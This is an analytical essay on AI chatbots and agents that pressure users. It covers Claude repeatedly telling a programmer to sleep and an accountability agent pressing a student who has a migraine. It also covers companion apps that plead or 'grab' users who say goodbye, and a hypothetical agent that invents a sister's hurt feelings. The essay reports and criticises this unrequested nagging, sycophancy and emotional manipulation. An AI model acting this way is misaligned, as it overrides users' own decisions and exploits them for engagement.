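Groll's claim covers only competent people. The wishes of a small child or a delirious patient still count, but as one consideration among others. This exception matters for a chatbot, which may be talking to someone who hasn't slept for four days and believes she no longer needs to. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 has Claude share its concerns openly when it notices signs of mania. Groll's argument allows that, though working late on some code isn't a sign of mania.

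### Three messages

Suppose a programmer gets her first message about sleep at 1 a.m. She may have lost track of time, in which case the message gives her useful information. Or she may have a deadline at nine and have decided at dinner to work through the night. Then the message implies that she has overlooked something obvious, and Tsai's complaint has some force. The chatbot usually can't tell which is true, but it can choose words that suit both cases. "It's 1 a.m., in case you've lost track" tells her the time and leaves the conclusion to her. Groll's test barely applies here, since she hasn't yet expressed a wish on the subject. A single message of this kind is at worst slightly presumptuous, and it sometimes helps.

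Suppose she answers, "I know, I'm finishing this tonight," and twenty minutes later Claude tells her to go to bed again. The second message gives no new reason, so it can only work by wearing her down or by implying that she didn't think properly the first time. It also fails Groll's test, because the chatbot has treated her answer as a weak objection. This is the third rung of the ladder, and "For the THIRD time tonight" is a bit higher because it scolds her. A second message would be easier to defend if something had changed. If she mentions at 3 a.m. that she is about to drive home, Claude has a new reason to speak, and her choice also affects other people on the road.

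The third message arrives at 8:30 in the morning. The usual defence of paternalism is that the person interfering knows better, but here the chatbot knows less than the user about what time it is. One wrong message is more an error than an insult, and "It's morning" should be enough to end it. If Claude persists after that, it is overriding her on a fact she is better placed to know. Even after one error, she will reasonably give less weight to Claude's next piece of advice, including sound advice, so a chatbot that can't check the local time shouldn't base advice on it.

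### The case for break reminders

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users called the messages "thoughtful". That is understandable, since people absorbed in a task lose track of time, and many would be glad if a friend told them to go to bed. But the friend has usually earned the right to say it, and knows them well enough to judge when to stop reminding them.

Companies and legislators also favor some reminders to take a break. OpenAI added gentle reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. California went further with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

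The law requires reminders only when the company knows that the user is a minor. By default, the company must show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, saying that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. A fifteen-year-old who chats from 4:00 to 10:30 p.m. would get at least two.

SB 243 therefore offers little support for Claude telling people to go to bed. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. The notices also avoid most of what annoyed people about Claude. They are based on elapsed time, so they can't get the time of day wrong, and everyone gets the same words, so no one has reason to feel singled out. They do come back after a refusal, but that is easier to justify for a child, because a child's wishes about her own good don't settle the matter the way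 an adult's do.

### What developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both try to combine concern for users with respect for their choices. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It also describes "various forms of paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful" and lists lecturing people who haven't asked for it as a familiar fault of over-cautious models. Under the constitution, users have a right to make decisions about their own lives. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

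OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says that a model should point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, while respecting her autonomy and avoiding preaching.

By either document's standard, a chatbot's first mention of the hour is acceptable and its third demand for sleep is a fault. But the constitution's wording differs slightly from Groll's. To "weigh" autonomy against welfare, even while favoring autonomy, is to treat a person's will as one very strong reason among others. This makes no practical difference for sleep, but where the danger is greater, a model trained to weigh might keep pressing a competent adult who has already given her answer.

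A company that trains a model never to nag may also make it too quick to agree with users. Anthropic took real conversations in which older versions of Claude may have been too eager to please and had newer models continue them. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which it found "can sometimes feel excessive to the user", and says it reduced this tendency in Opus.

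### When users hand over their judgement

The largest study of how a chatbot can undermine people's judgement is mostly about this opposite problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives these approximate rates:

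| Kind | What could happen | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe false things | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets Claude decide what is right or what matters | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user lets Claude make or carry out personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

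In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users that strangers were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

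These figures measure risk, and there is less evidence of actual harm. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over weeks.

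The study is an even poorer guide to unwanted pressure. Anthropic concludes that the problem came from people "voluntarily ceding" their judgement and Claude going along with it, not from Claude pushing them. A programmer who refuses three times when Claude tells her to go to bed hasn't ceded her judgement, so the ratings would probably miss her conversation even if the first model didn't discard it as technical. The low rates therefore don't show that Claude rarely nags.

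People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but not when they had acted on false beliefs. Approval in the moment, such as users calling the sleep messages thoughtful, is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has treated someone well. Annoyance is also unreliable, since a programmer who swears at Claude for a sleep message at 1 a.m. may be glad of it the next day.

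## Agents that people ask to hold them to their own plans

Unlike Claude's users, who had not asked for bedtime messages, some people put real effort into getting an agent to nag them. They tell it to check on them, follow up and accept no excuses, usually about plans they have made only with themselves. If pressure from an agent is ever respectful, it should be in these cases.

### What people set up

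*Building an AI housewife*, a blog post from 2026, calls being nagged about taxes and doctor's appointments "a luxury". Its writer has no partner and wanted to take some of the burden off their parents, so they built an agent to do the nagging. It sends an agenda over WhatsApp at 7 a.m. and, at 9 p.m., a message about going to bed. It does its nagging in a weekly session that the writer starts, pointing out slipping habits and asking why things didn't get done. If the writer announces an hour of reading, the agent also asks an hour later how it went.

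Turtleand, in *AI Agents as Accountability Partners*, describes a harsher agent. Every morning it checks GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for new work on its user's side project, so the user can't lie to it about progress. It sends one reminder after one missed day, two after two missed days, and four a day after three or more. The number of reminders depends only on missed days, so the agent treats a programmer who is avoiding the project the same as one who has dropped it. Turtleand doesn't report whether the system worked.

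Other requests are vaguer. In *The power of an accountability buddy*, a blogger whose friends were too busy or too polite to help uses an agent that records promised gym days and watches for excuses. *How I'm using AI in my personal life* gives a prompt for a brutally honest mentor who "won't tolerate excuses". Turtleand knows how many messages to expect and what will stop them. Someone who asks an agent to tolerate no excuses has agreed to pressure in general, and may not have thought about what the agent should do when the excuse is a good one.

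In *My AI agent is making me lamer*, Desai (2026) describes getting what most of these people want. She used to put off haircuts, budgeting and doctor's appointments, but now her agent "just pings me and does the work for me," and her inbox is nearly empty. Counting finished chores would miss that she also feels less interesting now that she spends her late evenings asking the agent about discounts instead of reading and wandering around online.

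### What researchers have found

Studies are a better guide than blog posts, because people who give up on a nagging agent after a week seldom write about it. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, describes a 14-day study of 12 graduate students in October 2024. An agent named PITCH, built on GPT-4, messaged them in the chat app Slack each morning to ask about their plans and each evening to ask how the day had gone. The students spent one week with a version that kept the same general aim every day and one week with a version that picked a specific goal, such as mindfulness or a block of concentrated work.

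Many users treated PITCH as someone they had to answer to. Five sent unprompted progress reports, including the "having lunch now" message quoted in the paper's title. Eleven refused a suggestion at least once, and users explained 39% of the refusals, much as people soften a refusal to another person.

PITCH made poor use of the explanations. One student wrote that they had a lot of work but also a migraine. PITCH expressed sympathy and proposed a distraction-free session for later. The student said they would start when they felt better, and PITCH asked for one to two hours immediately after that, "to maximize productivity". When the student mentioned a class, PITCH proposed a session after it and tried to fix a time, and the student answered, "No thanks". Students agreed more often with the version with specific goals than with the general one (10.5% of their turns against 6.6%), but they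 also refused about three times as often (3.7% against 1.2%).

About a third of the 336 conversations ended with the student not replying. This was not necessarily resistance, because PITCH always sent the last message, even after a student had said "Bye" twice, so silence was the only way to end a conversation. Nearly all the students were computer scientists. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows how people talk to such an agent but not whether the agent helps them get more done.

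*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) came closer to testing that. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals in one of three ways: with an AI coach called Leon, with a written questionnaire on the same topics, or with no help. Two weeks later, the 323 who had returned and passed the attention checks rated their own progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. People who used Leon reported clearly more progress than those who had no help, but the researchers couldn't distinguish Leon's effect from the questionnaire's.

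People who had talked to Leon felt more accountable, and Schimpf and colleagues estimate that this feeling added 0.15 points of progress compared with the questionnaire. The gain is small, and the estimate is shaky because the researchers could randomise who talked to Leon but not who felt accountable. Leon also held only one conversation with each person, so the trial tests the effect of telling an agent one's goals and provides little evidence about being pressed about them afterwards.

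Two other trials are less encouraging. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), with 543 participants, guidance from a chatbot improved people's goals but did not increase their commitment or their intention to act. *Bloom* (2025) reports on a four-week trial in which 54 people either used an AI exercise coach or went without it. Those with the coach believed more strongly that exercise was doing them good, but their activity trackers showed no clear advantage. None of these three trials tested an agent that keeps pressing after a refusal, which is what Turtleand and the others want.

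### The case for asking

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He begs, they tie him tighter, and everyone survives. Accusing the crew of paternalism would be odd, since they followed his orders.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used Ulysses' story as the model for self-binding. A perfectly rational man could listen to the Sirens and sail on. Ulysses knows he can't, so he has himself tied to the mast while he is still calm. For Elster, binding oneself requires setting up something in the outside world, because a person can quietly drop a private resolution. An agent told to message its user on Wednesday meets this requirement, but it binds the user only weakly if the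 user can mute it.

The economist Thomas Schelling, writing mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, described people as if two selves took turns in charge. One destroys the cigarettes, and a few hours later the other is looking for an open shop. The first can use the same tactics against the second as against any opponent, such as removing options, adding penalties for giving in, or recruiting a helper. Schelling also pointed out that the law won't enforce a promise to oneself, because the person who is owed the promise can always cancel it. Someone who wants to be held to a plan therefore has to find a helper, and an AI agent is cheap and available at any hour.

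Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives a deeper reason for helping. Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug, he does what he wants in one sense, but the craving has moved him against his own will. A friend who helps him resist is helping him do what he wills.

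Together these ideas seem to answer the charge of paternalism, since the user has consented. They also weaken Tsai's complaint about advice that conveys distrust, because the user was the first to say that she didn't trust herself. This defence works only if the user made the request herself, so an arrangement that her partner sets up needs a different one.

### Sunday and Wednesday

On Sunday, a user tells her agent, "Do not let me skip the tax return." She plans to do it on Wednesday evening, nine days before the deadline. When the agent reminds her at seven on Wednesday, she replies, "Stop." She is obliged to file the return, but doing it that evening is only her plan.

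There is a good case for holding her to what she said on Sunday. She was planning for this moment, and an instruction not to let her skip has no effect if she can skip just by saying "stop". She also had the whole week in mind, along with the shoebox of receipts and how she felt after filing late last year. She wanted to be able to make a plan that would hold even when she was in a bad mood, and the agent takes that away if it gives in at her first complaint.

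One reason to defer to what she wants on Wednesday is that she may know things she didn't know on Sunday. An employer's form may not have arrived, or her son may be ill. She is also the one who has to put up with the messages. People can normally withdraw consent to something while it is happening, even if they gave it sincerely, just as a boxer who agreed to ten rounds may stop before the tenth. Her judgement on Sunday isn't obviously wiser either, because it is easy to make an ambitious plan without allowing for how tired she will be on Wednesday.

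Frankfurt's theory doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so we need some further reason to treat it as the view of the whole person. She may also have changed her mind at both levels by Wednesday, so that she wants to skip the return and is content to want that. Groll's point that the decision is hers doesn't settle the matter either, because she has made two conflicting decisions.

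Ulysses had an easier problem than a user who asks an agent to hold them to a plan. He faced death, everyone knew when the danger would end, and the song was certain to make his judgement worthless. The ropes also held him in place. An agent can't make anyone fill in a tax return, so if it keeps pressing, it will certainly annoy the user, who is probably just tired, and it may not help.

What the agent needs to know is whether "stop" is a lapse or a change of mind. In a lapse, she still accepts Sunday's reasons but isn't acting on them. After a change of mind, she no longer accepts them, or has found better ones. Several signs help to tell the two apart:

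- She foresaw the obstacle. If she said on Sunday that she would claim to be tired, then being tired on Wednesday is what she asked for help with. A missing form is new.
- She offers another plan. "Saturday morning, when I have the form" changes the plan, while "later" usually just escapes from it.
- Her answer lasts. A craving or a bad mood tends to pass by morning, and a decision usually doesn't.

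None of these is conclusive. A person can change her mind without giving a reason, and anyone who wants to skip can invent one. An agent that demands reasons before it will stop also makes itself the judge of whether they are good enough, which is how PITCH ended up negotiating with a user over a migraine. An agent can instead ask one question: "Skip it for tonight, or drop the whole arrangement?" Only the user can answer that, and either answer ends the messages for the evening.

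### What happens to people who bind themselves

Economists have tested stronger versions of Sunday's request, called commitment devices. These are arrangements people make now to make a plan harder to abandon later. Three of the best-known trials took place in the Philippines.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) had a bank offer 710 clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they chose. The account paid no extra interest, so the lock was its only attraction. Even so, 202 people (28%) opened one, which is good evidence that a substantial minority of people want to be held to their plans. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

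However, half of the accounts never received a deposit after the opening one, and only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year. Ashraf and colleagues also gave a third group the same encouragement to save but no locked account. On average, offering the lock didn't increase savings significantly more than encouragement alone, but it did make people more likely to save at least something extra.

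Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harder case by offering 781 smokers an account in which they could deposit money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity. Only 83 people (11%) signed the contract, depositing about $11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave everyone a surprise test. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which only about 9% to 15% had quit.

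That is a large improvement for such a stubborn habit, and it lasted after the threat of losing the deposit had ended. But 66% of the people who signed failed the first test and lost their deposits. (Karlan disclosed that he was also president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts.) A bank employee visited most clients every week to collect a deposit, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits rather than the money. For an agent's designer this is the most important gap in the study, because an agent can easily imitate the visits. The visits ended once a client missed three deposits in a row, which happened to 89% of those who failed and 14% of those who succeeded.

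*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) reports the most troubling results. Anett John studied 913 people in low-income areas and offered half of them an account with weekly or fortnightly deposits. Each client chose her own savings goal, schedule and penalty for falling behind. Of those offered the account, 27% took it. It raised average savings by about $10, roughly three times as much as an account that only locked money up. Yet 55% of the clients (63 people) defaulted and paid the penalty, usually about a day's wage. Thirty-five of them never made a second deposit, and 31 lost everything they had put in.

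Most clients either stopped at once or finished the whole plan, so bad luck doesn't explain the failures well. Random emergencies would have made people drop out gradually over the months. John thinks many clients chose a penalty too small to work.

For example, suppose a user has a tax return due on Wednesday night. She finds doing it as unpleasant as losing $100, and missing the deadline brings a $150 fine next month. On Sunday, both the work and the fine are in the future, and she would rather do the work than pay the larger fine. On Wednesday, the work is immediate, and she gives future losses only half their weight, so the fine feels like $75 and she skips the return.

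She knows this about herself but underestimates it. On Sunday she predicts that she will give future losses 60% of their weight, so the fine would feel like $90, which is too little to get the return done. She adds a $20 penalty, payable next month, so that the total of $170 will feel like $102, which would be just enough. On Wednesday it feels like $85, so she skips the return and loses $170 instead of $150. A penalty of more than $50 would have worked. She would have chosen a bigger penalty or none if she had known herself perfectly, and she wouldn't have signed up if she had known nothing about the problem. The risk is therefore to people who are only partly aware of it.

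John's data fit this fairly well. People whose answers showed impatience about the present, but who said they were seldom tempted, were more likely to sign up and then default. Those who admitted to strong temptation tended either to decline or to choose larger penalties. This can't be the full explanation, because her test identified only 22% of the defaulters as impatient in this way. Clients with little say over their household's money also defaulted more often, perhaps because their families objected to the weekly deposits.

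The lesson for requested pressure is that people can consent to it without benefiting from it. John's clients had a clear explanation of the terms and a week to think before paying in anything, but they misjudged how they would behave. Similarly, a user may ask for three stern messages when only ten would move her, and never file her tax return. Her request still answers the charge of paternalism, but it is weak evidence that the pressure will do her any good.

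This doesn't mean agents should be harsher than people ask. John points out that high minimum penalties would drive away people who need only a small push, along with those who don't realise they need a large one. Letting people learn from a first attempt seems more promising. When she offered a second round, 71% of those who had defaulted declined, compared with 35% of those who had succeeded. An agent could teach the same lesson with less loss to the user. *The power of an accountability buddy* recommends a trial of two to four weeks with a human partner, and an agent could end such a trial by saying, "I pressed you 14 times and you did the task twice. Do you want to continue?"

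### What "stop" should do

The simplest rule is that the agent always stops as soon as she tells it to. Nobody can get trapped, and the agent never has to guess what she really wants, but she can't bind herself even when she would like to. Sunday's request is still useful under this rule, because she gets the reminder, and having to type "stop" to something she has made a promise to may make her reconsider. The students who reported to PITCH without being asked did so under no threat.

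Under a second rule, "stop" takes effect after a delay that she agreed to on Sunday, such as half an hour. This suits brief temptations, like a cigarette, because a craving may fade in that time while a real decision will last. It suits a tax return less well, because the return will be just as tedious half an hour later. The agent also has to stay quiet during the delay, since continuing to argue would mean ignoring her request to stop.

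The third rule lets the agent continue, but only within limits she set at the start. On Sunday she might allow two more messages after a refusal, with none after nine in the evening and none to anybody else, and say that illness or a missing document cancels the arrangement. The savings accounts in the first Philippine trial worked like this, with contractual exceptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family and moving away. This rule gives the most weight to what she asked for on Sunday. It also depends most on her foresight at that point, which John's clients lacked, and no list of exceptions can cover everything that might happen by Wednesday.

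When a user tells an agent to stop holding her to a plan, it should stop at once unless she has specifically asked it to do otherwise, because wrongly continuing is usually worse than wrongly stopping. If it stops during a lapse, she loses an evening and can start again another day. If it continues after she has changed her mind, it is badgering a competent adult about her own plan. When the deadline is that same night, stopping by mistake does more harm, so the agent can fairly reply once, "Stopped. The return is due at midnight, and the fine is $150," and leave the decision to her.

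A user who wants more pressure than this should be able to ask for it, for a few weeks at a time, as long as some command always ends the arrangement immediately. "Don't let me skip" is too vague to count as asking. The agent can find out what she wants by asking on Sunday, while she is in the mood to plan, "If you tell me to stop on Wednesday, should I drop it, or ask you once more on Thursday morning?"

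## Companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot may plead with her to stay, even though she has no obligation to do so. This differs from an agent that presses a user to file her tax return at her own request, because she does have to file it.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Such replies imply an obligation to the chatbot that the user never took on, and press her to meet it by staying. She didn't ask for this pressure, and the app's maker gains from it, because most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases and benefit from longer chats.

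### How the apps answered

Most people close the window without saying goodbye, which leaves the app no farewell to respond to. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in about 12% of those with two newer AI companions. Farewells appeared in more than half of very long conversations, so the users who chat most are also the most likely to say goodbye.

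The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o model played the user, although the paper's abstract calls the results "real farewells". After four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two people read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the chatbot implied that her leaving would hurt it, and in 20% it pressed her for an answer ("Wait, what? You're just going to leave?"). In 16%, it hinted at something she would miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). In 13%, it wrote as if it could stop her, for instance by grabbing her arm, and in 3% it carried on as if she hadn't said goodbye. Some replies used more than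 one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 27% and Chai to 14%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but a single app can't show whether its business model is the reason.

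These figures date from the spring of 2025 at the latest, and companies change their models often. Some of the apps may also have an excuse. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and Character.ai's users write its characters themselves. A user who picks a jealous vampire for a romantic story has arguably asked for a character who objects when she leaves. Replika doesn't have this excuse, because it advertises a single companion "who cares".

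### How long people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then had to send a goodbye and got one of six replies at random. They could then click a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

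| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Hints at one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

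All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The increase in engagement of up to 14 times reported in the abstract refers to messages, and it is so large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so the results may not apply to people who need to leave.

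Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. For the other tactics, anger helped to explain why people sent more messages, though not why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues connect this anger with reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. Some people wrote back just to tell the chatbot off. A company that counts replies as engagement would record those complaints as a success, as it would if a user answered an agent's every reminder with "stop it".

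The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and replied politely in 43%. One person, whose arm Jessie had just "grabbed", offered to talk again after eight that evening. The Chicago households who gave to a fundraiser they would rather have avoided had a similar problem, but they were dealing with a person.

Guilt explained none of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to become close to Jessie. They repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 other people, and the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but even the longer chats were with a stranger. A personal agent may have months of shared history with its user and can also appeal to her obligations to real people, so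 guilt could work much better for it than it did for Jessie.

The last column of the table shows which tactics might drive customers away. Pleading and grabbing made people much more inclined to leave the app and to warn others about it. The hint, which held people longest, did neither, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. People were stating their intentions about an imaginary app, so the results may overstate how many would leave. If the results are roughly right, the risk of losing customers will discourage companies from pleading and grabbing but not from using the hint.

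### Four accounts of manipulation

Most people would call these farewells manipulative, but it is harder to say why, and the answer affects which of a personal agent's messages are manipulative too. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle lists ten methods a person might turn to after failing to persuade someone to do something. They include charming them, exaggerating, making them feel guilty, threatening to sulk and continually nagging them. Noggle says each could reasonably be called manipulation, though he expects some disagreement.

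*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way that the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice if they tried. In one example, someone gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that their mother is coming to visit. The partner then acts for reasons that someone else planted, so the decision is no longer fully their own. Open influence is different because people can take it into account when they decide.

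A second account treats manipulation as trickery. In a 1996 paper, Noggle pointed out that we hold mental states to standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. A companion that says it needs its user does this by trying to make her feel guilty about closing an app. On this account, manipulation is wrong because it leads her into a mistake.

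The third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient, still unconvinced, takes it because refusing would be awkward. The doctor hasn't forced him, since he could have refused without overwhelming difficulty, but the awkwardness influenced him more than the drug's merits did. Noggle notes that most defenders of this view claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

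On the fourth account, which is Klenk's, manipulation is wrong because the manipulator neglects the other person's reasons. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk describes a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do something and makes no effort to show her a good reason for doing it. If his method does reveal one, it does so by accident. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) compares this with Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who means to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

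Klenk's account of manipulation suits software because it doesn't require a wish to deceive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers instructed the apps to plead or the behaviour emerged in training, and whether the designers know how common it is. Klenk argues that a program built to maximise some behaviour is manipulative almost by definition, because that aim displaces any aim of showing people reasons. But his account may be too broad. He accepts that a mother manipulates her son when she promises him chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now, although the promise gives him a reason to go.

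### Four messages about a sister

Suppose a user has promised to call her sister, whose birthday is today. Her agent could send any of these messages:

1. "You promised to call your sister today."
2. The same words for the tenth time, after she has answered "not now" to the others.
3. "Your sister will be hurt if you forget." This is true, because the sister said so in an email that the agent has read.
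4. "Your sister will be hurt if you forget." This time the agent has made it up, and the sister wouldn't mind at all.

The four accounts judge them as follows:

| Message | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | No | No | No | No, if the agent sends it to inform her |
| Tenth reminder | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the agent repeats it because repetition works |
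| Sister hurt, true | No | No, if the guilt is in proportion | Slightly | Depends on why the agent chose it |
| Sister hurt, invented | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Yes |

The invented message is manipulative to some degree on all four accounts, but the pressure account can't explain why it is so much worse than the true one. The user believes either message and feels equally bad about not calling, so both put the same pressure on her. Only the invented message is a lie, and the other accounts capture that difference better.

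An agent could also get the sister's feelings wrong by accident, for instance by misreading an old email. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because they require intent. Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whether the influencer must regard the belief as faulty or whether it is enough that the belief is faulty. The user is misled whether or not this counts as manipulation, so developers should require good evidence before an agent tells anyone how a third person feels.

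The true message may be the best of the four. A sister's hurt feelings are a large part of why the promise matters, and a user who has forgotten that would probably want to be reminded. The trickery account sensibly requires that the guilt fit the fault. That would allow "your sister will be hurt" but almost certainly not "your sister will never forgive you."

On Klenk's account, two agents could send this same true sentence and only one would be manipulating. The first chooses it because it explains why the call matters, while the second has tried 20 sentences on thousands of users and kept the one that led to the most calls. The difference matters even though the user gets the same accurate information from both, because the second agent would have sent her a false sentence if that had led to more calls. Klenk's test is also practical, because an inspector can check what a company trained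 its agent to maximise, although the user can't tell this from the message.

The agent's invented message is a lie, and it is hard to defend even if it leads to a happy phone call. In one of Noggle's cases, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her own decision not to go back to an abusive partner. Noggle finds it plausible that this is justified on balance, and also that an honest method would have been better. Much less is at stake in the phone call, and the agent could use a plain reminder instead. Claude's bedtime messages were a different kind of fault, since advice can be paternalistic without manipulating anyone.

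### Nagging that hides nothing

The accounts disagree most about the tenth reminder. It is accurate, and the user knows what the agent wants her to do. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly makes others feel guilty has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, which makes it attempted manipulation. But if an agent sends the same sentence ten times and never tries to hide anything, then on their account the tenth reminder isn't even attempted manipulation.

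Noggle considers nagging and peer pressure a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because they are hard to miss, yet people commonly count them as manipulation. He gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and whose intention is plain.

The trickery account has trouble here too, because a true reminder is still true when it is repeated for the tenth time. The philosopher Michael Cholbi offers one way to save the account. He suggests that wearing down people's resistance can leave them with intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" similarly holds that pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which would itself be a mistake.

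Under the Mistake Account, this pressure manipulates some users but not others. Suppose the user meant to call her sister this evening, when her sister is home from work, but calls at lunchtime to stop the messages. If she still thinks she should have waited, she has made a mistake, and the agent has manipulated her. If she thinks a quiet afternoon is worth a slightly inconvenient call, her choice was sensible, and the agent hasn't manipulated her. An agent could then avoid counting as manipulative by becoming so annoying that any reasonable person would give in. Noggle could reply that such an agent is doing something else wrong, perhaps coercing her, but coercion seems too strong a word for ten text messages.

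The pressure account of manipulation fits this case most easily, because nagging is one of its standard examples. Several philosophers combine it with the trickery account and say that manipulation can be either. Noggle finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain what pressure and trickery have in common. The combination is still good enough for judging agents, since it counts a tenth reminder or an invented one as manipulation, but not a plain reminder.

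The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Her view is useful for judging the tenth reminder, because the user has already said "not now" nine times about how to spend her own afternoon, and the agent should respect that whether or not it is manipulating her. The term "manipulation" matters more in law, because a rule that forbids only deception doesn't cover an agent that nags openly.

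### What European law forbids

Designers class open nagging as a "dark pattern", an interface design that works against the people who use it. UXP2's *Nagging*, a page in a collection of dark patterns, describes repeated intrusions, such as pop-ups, that interrupt what a user is doing with something unrelated. It lists an example from Uber under "Driver Manipulation". The definition doesn't mention deception, so a truthful bill reminder that keeps appearing while the user is looking for a recipe would fit it.

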